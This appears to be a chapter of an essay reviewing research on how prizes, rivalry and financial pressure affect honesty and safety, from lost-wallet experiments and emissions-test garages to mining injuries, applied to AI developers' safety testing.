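Fifty dollars in a laboratory is a weak temptation, and people who know they are in an experiment may behave better than usual. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) used a stronger temptation and tested people who did not know they were being studied. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, theaters, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that somebody must have lost the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left.

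The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets holding $94.15. There, the rate rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the small sum and 72 percent with the large one.

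Fear of being caught doesn't seem to explain this. Security cameras, onlookers and state laws on lost property didn't meaningfully change the pattern. Employees also weren't returning the wallets and keeping the cash, since the wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money. In surveys, people didn't expect a larger reward for returning a wallet with more money.

Part of the explanation is concern for the owner. Employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is useless to anyone else. The rest appears to be a dislike of feeling like a thief. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained, and for many people that discomfort apparently grew faster than the temptation to keep the money.

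Ethics Unwrapped objects that the assistants set an example of honesty by handing the wallet in. That may have raised all of the return rates, and it might also explain part of the increase with the amount of money, because handing in $94 is a more impressive example than handing in an empty wallet. Even $94 is little compared with what a career or a company is worth, and a receptionist who kept the wallet could lose their job. Studies of fraud in booming stock markets are a better guide to how people behave with the much larger sums in company accounts.

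Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to predict the American return rates, with a bonus for accuracy. On average they guessed 73 percent for no money, 65 percent for the small sum and 55 percent for the large one. The average guesses of 279 leading academic economists were 69, 69 and 66 percent. Only 18 percent of the public sample and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted that the rate would rise with the amount of money. It seems obvious to most people that more money brings worse behavior, so the gold-rush argument can sound convincing before anyone has produced evidence for it, which is a reason to be careful with it.

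### Stock options and product recalls

Chief executives can gain much more than $94. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, management researchers at the University of Notre Dame, studied 386 of them at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that they compared the share of an executive's pay that came as stock options over two years with the company's product recalls in the following year. The companies made food, drinks, personal care products, drugs and medical devices, according to *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015). The researchers counted recalls of products that could cause serious harm or death, and of products that might cause temporary or treatable harm.

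Companies whose executives received more of their pay in options had more recalls. According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose the fixed price and the current price are both $100, and rushing out a product is equally likely to send the shares to $150 or to $40. A shareholder would gain $50 or lose $60 per share, an average loss of $5. An executive with an option would gain $50 or nothing, an average gain of $25, and so would expect to profit from a gamble that is bad for the company.

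The researchers measured the share of pay that executives received in options, not their total pay. The result therefore applies to rewards that protect executives from losses, and it doesn't show that larger rewards are dangerous in themselves. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, an option increases an executive's personal prize without changing the stake at risk.

Options had a weaker effect on long-serving executives and little or no effect on founders. Wowak suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own many shares, so they lose money when the price falls.

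But the study found a correlation, and the options may not have caused the recalls. A board that wants a bold strategy might grant more options, hire a more daring executive and approve more new products. Measuring pay before recalls shows which came first, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. Wowak said that options are not always to blame when a company recalls a product.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety because they depend on a company's willingness to admit a fault. In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes recalled faulty medical devices more slowly, and the delay was greater for the most serious faults. A founder's good record might therefore partly reflect slower recalls. This finding also complicates Wowak's suggestion that boards replace options with shares that executives must hold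 for years, because such shares would give executives more to lose from both an accident and its announcement.

### How a larger prize attracts rivals and shortens deadlines

In the die and wallet experiments, only one person could take the money, so a larger sum could worsen conduct only by tempting that person. Larger sums had little effect or improved conduct. In structural biology, a more valuable discovery also attracted other teams, which gave each team a deadline. Even without greed, a scientist who has spent years on a protein and wants the work to count has a reason to publish before someone else does.

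The type of misconduct may matter as much as the presence of rivals. Someone who reports a six after rolling a two knows they are lying, and someone who keeps a lost wallet knows it belongs to someone else. But a scientist who stops refining a model, or a developer that tests an AI system for two weeks instead of six, is judging whether the work is good enough. People can make that judgment without feeling dishonest, however large the prize. The honesty experiments may therefore understate how much larger rewards encourage cutting corners, even if their findings about lying are correct.

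These findings may also be too reassuring because of who took part. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies in which people could decide whether to participate after learning the rules, whereas people choose to join a gold rush. Hill and Stein's quality gap shrank by about a quarter when they compared each lead scientist's work only with that scientist's other work, so some of the gap may come from the kind of scientist that important proteins attract.

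The explanation based on rivals and deadlines fits all of this evidence, but none of these studies tests it directly, because they also differ in the people, the sums and the kind of misconduct. Experiments that keep the prize fixed and vary only the competition are a better test. Hill and Stein's survey comes close, since its second question changed the likelihood of a rival but not the project's importance.

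If the explanation is right, reducing the advantage of coming first should help even when the reward stays large. Several scientific journals have tried this by promising to consider papers whose main result another team has just published. The policy brief *Race to the bottom*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR, describes these "scoop protection policies" as a way to give the runner-up more of the credit.

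Structural biologists once had a stronger remedy. In the field's early days, a scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, often in print, and others usually left that protein alone, so the scientist could take as long as the work needed. Only the scientists themselves enforced this custom, and it broke down as their numbers grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

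## Evidence on whether rivalry worsens conduct

Hill and Stein's survey varied only the likelihood of a rival, but it asked scientists about an imaginary project. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who competed for real money in a game based on the SAFE and UNSAFE models of AI races. The participants were recruited online and paired with strangers.

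### An AI race for two pounds

Each player took the role of a technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between SAFE development, which moved them forward one step, and UNSAFE development, which moved them 1.5 steps. UNSAFE also earned more points in the round itself. Two SAFE players earned 1 point each and two UNSAFE players earned 2. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

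The winner could still lose all their points, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen UNSAFE. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At 60 percent, a winner who had chosen UNSAFE in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose SAFE would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose UNSAFE would each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. At the two higher risk levels, both players therefore had good reason to prefer that they both choose SAFE. But a single UNSAFE choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose SAFE.

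From the second round on, players chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent. They had also predicted that a person's taste for gambling would affect their choices, but the gambles players had picked in an earlier task did not predict how they raced. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose UNSAFE 64 percent of the time, only 8 percentage points more than at 90 percent.

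Real people responded to risk much less sharply than the simulated players in models of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, at its main settings, choose UNSAFE 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. To get close to what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players respond only weakly to what others earn and sometimes switch strategy at random.

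### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The table gives estimates from their fullest exploratory model and from the type of model they had planned in advance. A positive estimate means UNSAFE was more likely. An estimate of 0.61 would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing UNSAFE to 65 percent, and −0.30 would lower it to 43 percent.

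| What had happened so far | Exploratory model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent had just chosen UNSAFE | 0.61 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.28 (*p* = 0.057) |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.30 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.29 (*p* = 0.064) |
| The player had just chosen UNSAFE | −0.19 (could be chance) | −0.62 (*p* < 0.001) |
| The player had chosen UNSAFE in round one | 0.22 (*p* < 0.1) | not included |

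The evidence that people copied an unsafe opponent is fairly good. The estimated effect of copying is smaller in the planned model, which includes a separate usual level of UNSAFE play for each pair. But the players in each pair were strangers, so if both were reckless, one may have copied the other early on, and the planned model may understate the effect. Copying also makes more sense here than in the die-rolling experiments, because a careful player who ignores an unsafe rival loses the prize.

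The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The estimate of −0.30 applies only when both players had just chosen SAFE. When the player had just chosen UNSAFE and the opponent SAFE, the model's estimates add up to about 0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more UNSAFE play. A simpler model that averages over these situations also gives a small positive estimate. Any effect that exists could also come from the game's rules. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose UNSAFE and collect the higher payment each round without risk.

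The most important limitation is that Fernández Domingos and Han held the competition constant. Everyone had one rival and the same prize, and nobody played alone or received anything for coming second. The experiment therefore can't show whether the race made people less careful, only how they behaved once they were in it. The game also had no safety externality, because a setback harmed only the player who took the risk.

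### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues repeated the race with seven AI language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. People chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

People also varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns that began with both players choosing SAFE.

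The models also differed in which facts about the race best predicted their choices. Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts, including the round number and the maximum risk. The opponent's last choice was the most important fact for people, with 48 percent of the predictive weight, and for Claude Sonnet 5, with 51 percent. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but no single fact predicted its choices well.

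Even the effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). UNSAFE play didn't rise steadily as the number of players grew from three to five.

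It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22 percent of the time. These results are a reason not to substitute language models for people in studies of racing, since a researcher could get almost any answer by choosing a different model.

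### Forty-five experiments on one question

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, with one group that competed and one that did not. They chose at random from the 95 designs they received and ran 45 at the same time on a total of 18,123 people, about 400 per design.

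The experimental designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each correct answer. Those in the competitive group earned another 70 pence if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen rival, so they had an extra reason to lie. In another, the person who did best at a dull task in a group of 25 won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third design awarded only symbolic medals.

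On average, competition made conduct worse by 0.086 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, about 53 percent of the people who did not compete behaved better than the average competitor. The effect is probably real, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144, but it is less than half the size of what researchers usually call a small effect. In four designs, different numbers of people dropped out of the two groups, and without those designs the average falls to 0.066.

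Competition clearly or probably worsened conduct in seven of the 45 designs and improved it in two, and the other 36 showed no clear effect. Chance would produce some variation even if every design had the same true effect, but Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects differ, with a standard deviation of 0.169. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten.

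A team that ran one more experiment of this size could therefore expect a result anywhere between a harmful effect of 0.48 and a beneficial effect of 0.31. Even with unlimited participants, the range would be 0.42 harmful to 0.25 beneficial, because the team would have tested only one kind of competition and one kind of conduct. The same limitation applies to earlier studies, including an experiment in which people trading in a market were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life than people deciding alone. It would also apply to a version of the AI race that varied the number of rivals.

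Huber and colleagues tried to find out why competition did harm in some designs and not in others. They compared designs by whether they tested cheating, charity or generosity, whether the winner got money, and whether bad conduct helped someone win. Together these features explained only about 6 percent of the differences. If people cut corners in order to win, competition should do more harm when bad conduct helps, as it did in 26 of the 45 designs. The data don't clearly show this, but there are too few designs to rule it out. The competitors were strangers playing for small sums, with no customers or business to lose.

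### Garages that let cars pass

Companies in real markets can lose customers. In New York State, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested at a private garage of their choice. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price but could attract drivers by passing dirty cars. A mechanic could do this by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test.

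Cars passed 93 percent of the time. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 after adjusting for the neighborhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with one more rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. Each new rival had a smaller effect than the one before, but even the sixth had some.

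Garages with competitors nearby might pass more cars because garages cluster where cars are cleaner, or because they learn tricks from their neighbors. To test these explanations, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages belonging to organizations such as police departments, universities and electric companies, which tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise when other garages were nearby. Among garages open to the public, the effect of nearby competitors was stronger for older cars, whose results were easier to fake, and weak for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

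Garages had good reason to keep drivers happy. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and repairs and servicing for a single car could bring in more than $2,000 a year. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition most strongly. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages led the decline in standards rather than merely following established ones.

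This is good evidence that rivalry can cause firms to cut corners, because garages with more rivals nearby were less strict than others in the same market under the same rules. But the effect of each additional rival is small compared with the cheating that was already common. Earlier studies of an older type of test, in New York and elsewhere, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed.

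### Faster patches and fewer fines

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, its maker has to write a correction, or patch, before attackers can exploit it. Several companies' products often share the same flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies to measure how competition affects patching speed. Companies patched faster when direct rivals had the same flaw, but also when companies in other markets had it, which competition for customers can't explain. A likely reason is that one company's patch alerts attackers to the flaw, so the others have to hurry.

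Web browsers are an exception. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found that browser makers released security patches sooner when the market was more concentrated. Browsers are free and their makers earn money from advertising, so a company with most of the users may have the most to lose from a security scandal.

A fast patch also doesn't mean the program was safe when it went on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a model in which a software maker can profit by releasing a buggier product and fixing it later, since writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. Competition could therefore make companies less careful before release and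 more careful afterward. That is acceptable when a patch can fix a bug in time, but not when an accident could cause its harm on the first day.

The broadest study finds that competition improves conduct. In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues examined 8,427 US public companies from 2000 to 2018, using records of penalties that federal agencies and the Justice Department imposed for offenses including unsafe workplaces, pollution and fraud. Only 1,318 of the companies had any violations. The researchers measured competition by how closely changes in rivals' product descriptions matched a company's own description. Companies in the third of the sample facing the least competition had at least one violation in 17 percent of years, compared with 7.4 percent for those in the third facing the most. More competition was still associated with fewer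 violations after the researchers adjusted for company size, profits and industry.

To better isolate the effect of competition, the study examined 36 large tariff cuts that exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. From the three years before each cut to the three years after, penalties fell by about 19 percent relative to those at companies in industries without a cut. The estimate is barely statistically significant.

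In 2023 the researchers summarized an earlier version of this study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, where they described the tariff cuts as a natural experiment and called competition "an effective deterrent to corporate misconduct." In the later version they are "cautious about making causal claims," because the cuts may not have been entirely independent of what was happening in those industries. To explain the result, they first emphasized that competition keeps lax managers in line, but they now put more weight on customers, workers and investors, who can leave a badly behaved company more easily when it has rivals.

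Lower output might also explain some of the improvement. A manufacturer that loses sales to imports runs its factories less, so it has fewer chances to pollute or injure anyone. Chen and colleagues adjust for a company's assets, but output can fall faster than assets do. They also count only violations that authorities caught and punished, whereas Bennett and colleagues looked for cheating that regulators had mostly missed. Competition might reduce misconduct that companies expect to come to light while encouraging misconduct they can hide. However, companies in more competitive markets had fewer workplace injuries and appeared to spend more on safety, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

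### What customers want and what they can see

Competition pushes firms toward what customers want, which explains much of why it weakens emissions tests at garages but speeds up security patches for software. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution harms everyone who breathes the air. Companies that buy software want security flaws fixed because attackers could steal their data.

Customers must also be able to see what they are getting, as Askell and colleagues argued. But this makes matters worse if customers don't want the safeguard. Drivers learned immediately whether their cars had passed, so they could easily reward a lenient garage.

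Pollution by large companies doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Most of the harm falls on outsiders, yet Chen and colleagues found fewer environmental violations in competitive markets. A company's sales also grew more slowly after an environmental violation, especially if it had strong competitors. Perhaps some customers will punish a company for harming others once a regulator has publicly fined it. Investors seem to care less. Share prices fell clearly after violations that hurt customers or workers in the most competitive markets, but the reaction to environmental violations was too small to distinguish from chance.

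A firm's conscience may also matter. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which markets with many small competitors resist misconduct if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Deciding whether to dump poison might provoke one, but deciding whether to erase a fault code or end a test two weeks early probably wouldn't.

The explanation about customers is still a hypothesis, because it comes from results already known in a few markets. Nobody has yet tested its predictions about AI companies.

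| Safeguard in an AI product | Do customers want it? | Can they see whether it works? | Who suffers without it? | Likely effect of closer rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer made-up answers | Yes | Often | Mostly the customer | More effort |
| Protection of customers' data | Yes | Rarely, until it fails | The customer and people in the data | More effort if failures become public |
| Less flattery | Often not | Rarely | Mostly the customer | Less effort |
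| Refusal to help with fraud or hacking | Some do, some don't | Yes, when the model refuses | Mostly other people | Less effort |
| Tests for models that might escape or attack other computers | Probably, but few would pay for them | No | Mostly other people | Less effort |

Competition should therefore encourage some kinds of "AI safety" work and discourage others. Under competitive pressure, a developer could spend less on the last kind of test in the table and still truthfully report that its products had become more reliable.

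Refusals are the closest match to the emissions test. A criminal who wants help with a fraud will try another model if the first one refuses. Honest customers also leave if a model often refuses harmless requests, so a developer that loosens its limits may gain far more honest customers than criminals. The success of Stable Diffusion, which had fewer limits than Dall-E 2, fits this prediction, and it was a newcomer, like the most lenient garages. But a bank or a school may prefer a model with strict limits because a looser one could produce something embarrassing. The effect of competition should therefore depend on which customers a developer wants.

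The pressure on AI developers may be weaker than it was on the garages, because developers can also compete on price, speed and ability. A garage that charged the same as its neighbors had few other ways to stand out. But a customer who can switch to another AI model in an afternoon is more like the ordinary drivers than the owners of luxury cars.

The garages may be an even better guide to how AI auditors would behave. The state had given them the job of enforcing a common rule on cars they didn't make, but the cars' owners chose and paid them. Bennett and colleagues compare this to "audit shopping," in which companies look for a lenient accountant, and cite a study in which credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. If AI developers can choose among competing auditors, each auditor will have the same reason to be lenient. Competition affected the garages' results even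 though New York revoked the licenses of 66 testing stations in 2010 and suspended 109, after nearly 7,000 inspections. Having a regulator assign the auditors would remove much of this problem, since an auditor that failed a model would not lose the developer's business.

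## Evidence on whether firms are less careful in good times or in bad

A garage that passes a car that should fail its emissions test may be seeking extra profit or struggling to pay its rent. The New York emissions data don't show which. The motive matters in a gold rush because a boom should make firms safer if they cut corners for lack of money, but more dangerous if they do so because every lost hour costs more when business is good.

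Earlier research supported both the idea that firms are less careful in good times and the idea that they are less careful in bad times. Across a whole economy, workplace injury rates tend to rise in booms. Yet individual firms tend to have more accidents when their profits are low or they have trouble borrowing. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines American metal mines to explain how both could be true.

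### Two effects of a high gold price

In an example with invented numbers, a gold mine can prevent injuries in two ways. It can stop work for a day of safety training, which loses 100 ounces of gold and prevents injuries that would cost the mine $150,000. It can also replace a worn hoist cable, which costs $50,000 and prevents injuries that would cost it $80,000.

At $1,000 an ounce, the training costs $100,000 in lost gold, so the mine does it. At $2,000 an ounce, it costs $200,000, and the mine skips it. The cable is worth buying at either price, but a mine that can't borrow may put it off until a high gold price brings in cash. A jump in the price can therefore make the same mine skip the training and buy the cable, so injuries could rise or fall.

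Coal mining offers some evidence that improving safety reduces output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines in states where another mine had just had a disaster, which made managers expect accidents to cost them more. In the second year after the disaster, productivity at these mines was 11 percent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 percent lower.

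Charles and colleagues studied about 2,500 mines that produced 16 metals and ores between 1983 and 2015. About seven in ten were gold mines. World metal prices provide a natural experiment because no single American mine is large enough to influence them. In 2014 the United States produced less than 10 percent of the world's supply of every metal in the study except molybdenum. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to safety at American mines. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold so much aluminum that the world price fell, with little effect on the prices of other metals.

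When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, the mine's injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent in the following quarter. If the same relationship holds for large changes, injuries per worker would rise by about 11 percent when the price doubled. Severe injuries also rose, so the increase wasn't only due to workers feeling freer to report minor ones. Future prices did not predict injuries, which makes coincidence less likely.

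New workers explain part of the increase. Injuries rose among both new and experienced miners, but more than twice as fast among those with less than three years in the industry. Most metal miners earned wages based on time, not output, so the pressure to hurry probably came from managers. For each 1 percent rise in price, government inspectors on routine visits also found 0.13 percent more safety violations and about 0.05 percent more violations that they blamed on serious negligence by the mine's operator.

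### More dangerous work or just more work

Charles and colleagues conclude that each worker's risk rose, but their figures leave some doubt. A 1 percent rise in price increased working hours by 0.33 percent and injuries by only 0.14 percent. If both figures applied to the same mines, injuries per hour would have fallen.

They may not apply to the same mines, because small mines could have added much of the extra work while most injuries happened at large ones. The way the study measures injury rates may also matter. A mine with no injuries in either of two quarters has a rate of zero in both, however many hours it adds, so its extra hours of safe work don't lower the estimate. Violations also rose by less than hours did. The study gives strong evidence that high prices lead to more injuries, and weaker evidence that they make each hour of work more dangerous.

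The total number of accidents may matter more to people outside a firm than the accident rate. If an AI developer released twice as many models and tested each as carefully as before, the public would still face roughly twice as many chances of an accident.

### When only the cash changes

Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. If the price of silver rises, a company that owns a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend at both, but an hour of work at the gold mine is worth no more than before. Charles and colleagues found that when the average price of the metals from a mine's sister mines rose by 1 percent, the mine's own injury rate fell by 0.021 percent. As a check, they repeated the test with the price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce, and found no effect.

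At the same mines, a 1 percent rise in the price of their own metal raised the injury rate by about 0.12 percent. That is nearly six times as much, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a mine may receive only a small part of a sister mine's extra profit.

Mines that belong to a larger group can already draw on money from the rest of the group, so a high price should do less to relieve a cash shortage. Their injury rates rose by 0.164 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, compared with 0.074 percent at stand-alone mines. The difference is in the expected direction but falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level (*p* = 0.058).

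Cash also seems to improve safety outside mining. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a government survey covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of its assets, injury rates at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably didn't cause the borrowing, but bad management could still have caused both the borrowing and the injuries.

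Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three outside events that changed how much cash companies had:

- A 2004 law let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injury rates fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces at companies without them.
- Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008. Injury rates rose at companies that had a lot of debt falling due within a year.
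- Oil climbed from around $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell back. When it was expensive, injury rates fell at workplaces that oil companies owned outside the oil business.

From these events, Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that extra cash flow worth 14.6 percent of a company's assets would reduce its injury rate by 8 to 12 percent. That would be a very large windfall for most companies. The tax holiday and the credit crisis were less than a third of that size and changed injury rates by only 2 to 3 percent.

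Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 oil companies. In the credit crisis test, injury rates at the two groups of companies followed different trends before the crisis. But the three events affected largely different companies and the results were all in the same direction, so together they are fairly good evidence that a shortage of cash makes workplaces less safe.

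Airlines also had more accidents after less profitable years. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

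The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it doesn't arise only because good managers both earn profits and avoid accidents. It appeared mainly among small and medium-sized airlines, and the six largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to borrow, or regulators may have watched them more closely. Poor profits could also have made airlines careless by leaving them less to lose, as Keeley argued about banks. Rose's data can't separate this effect from a shortage of cash.

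### Pressure to hit a target

A profitable company can still be under financial pressure if investors expect more. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compared injuries at companies by how close their profits came to stock analysts' forecasts. The study used more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

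Companies that met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, had injury rates 5 to 15 percent higher than companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. At their typical workplace, about one worker in 24 had a reported injury, compared with one in 27 at the other companies. Companies that just met the forecast had more injuries when their employees produced more and when they cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

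Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that the link between earnings expectations and workplace injuries was weaker in states with expensive injury insurance and at companies with many government contracts. Injuries cost companies more in both cases, since they raise insurance costs and governments often turn away bidders with poor safety records. The link was also weaker where unions were strong.

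The study found a correlation, and companies that just meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But a busy period alone is an unlikely explanation, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the same problem.

A later study of airlines found a similar pattern. Management researcher Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target.

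Airlines doing much worse than usual were safer than those that were nearly on target, which complicates Rose's finding. One possible reason is that an airline can make up a small shortfall by hurrying, but not a large one. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to meet a target, and thinks people take risks to reach goals without realizing it.

Lenders can create similar pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors intervened to cut costs. Cost pressure can also affect a single plant in a very large company. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

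Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and discuss safety more when they present their results. Analysts may therefore monitor a company's safety record, even though its managers may be tempted to neglect safety to meet the analysts' forecasts.

### Good times have two parts

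Most of these results make sense if good times bring both a high return to speed and plentiful cash, which affect safety in opposite ways.

| What changed | Return to speed | Cash | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a mine's own metal rose | Higher | More | Rose |
| The price of a sister mine's metal rose | Same | More | Fell |
| Companies could bring home foreign profits cheaply | About the same | More | Fell |
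| A lot of debt fell due during the credit crisis | Same or lower | Less | Rose |
| Profits came close to a forecast | Higher until the quarter ended | Varied | Higher |

Only the mining study measured both effects in the same firms, and there the return to speed mattered more than cash. But in an industry where most safety measures are expensive but take little time, cash could matter more, and a boom could make firms safer.

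### Rich companies that are short of chips

AI developers in 2026 are in much the same position as a gold mine when the price of gold jumps. They have a lot of money and strong reasons to hurry. Their computing power is like the miners' working hours, because safety tests compete for it with training and paying customers.

Money can quickly pay for more safety researchers, outside auditors and better security, but it helps less when chips or time are scarce. The mining results therefore suggest that an AI boom could increase the number of people working on safety while reducing the time and computing power available to test each model. Looking only at a developer's safety budget would miss that reduction.

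Google's advertising profits can pay for its AI research without making it more urgent to release a model, a little like the profits of sister mines supporting a mine in the same group. That should help with safety measures that only cost money. But when a metal's price rose, injuries increased most at mines that belonged to larger groups, so a rich parent company may do little to reduce the temptation to hurry.

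Developers that spend ahead of their revenue have to keep persuading investors that growth will continue. If Caskey and Ozel's findings apply to AI, Anthropic, now a listed company, should be most tempted to shorten its testing when it is just short of a forecast. For a young company, though, sales forecasts may matter most, and Caskey and Ozel studied only profits.

A slump could also affect AI differently from mining. When the price of gold falls, a mine has less money but also less reason to hurry, and on balance injuries fall. An AI slump that began because customers lost interest might have the same effect. But if investors withdrew while customers still wanted better models, developers would have less money and just as much reason to hurry. That is probably the worst combination for safety, so a fall in AI share prices would not by itself show that developers would become more careful.

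### Harm to workers and harm to outsiders

These studies mostly concern workers. When a worker is injured, the employer loses production and may have to pay higher wages and insurance premiums. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, although they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. A company with spare cash therefore has a financial reason to replace a dangerous machine.

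A firm has no financial reason to make a machine safer if the machine endangers only outsiders who can't recover damages. California's hydraulic gold mines were very profitable, yet their debris buried farms. The finding that more cash improves safety may therefore not apply to harm that a developer never has to pay for.

The finding about speed should apply more widely, because hurried work can cause accidents whoever gets hurt. Pollution, which mostly harms a company's neighbors, provides some direct evidence of this. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which American companies released 15 percent more toxins when they just met or beat their forecasts. But a company can cut only the safety effort it was already making, so a developer that never tested for harm to outsiders would look no worse in a boom.

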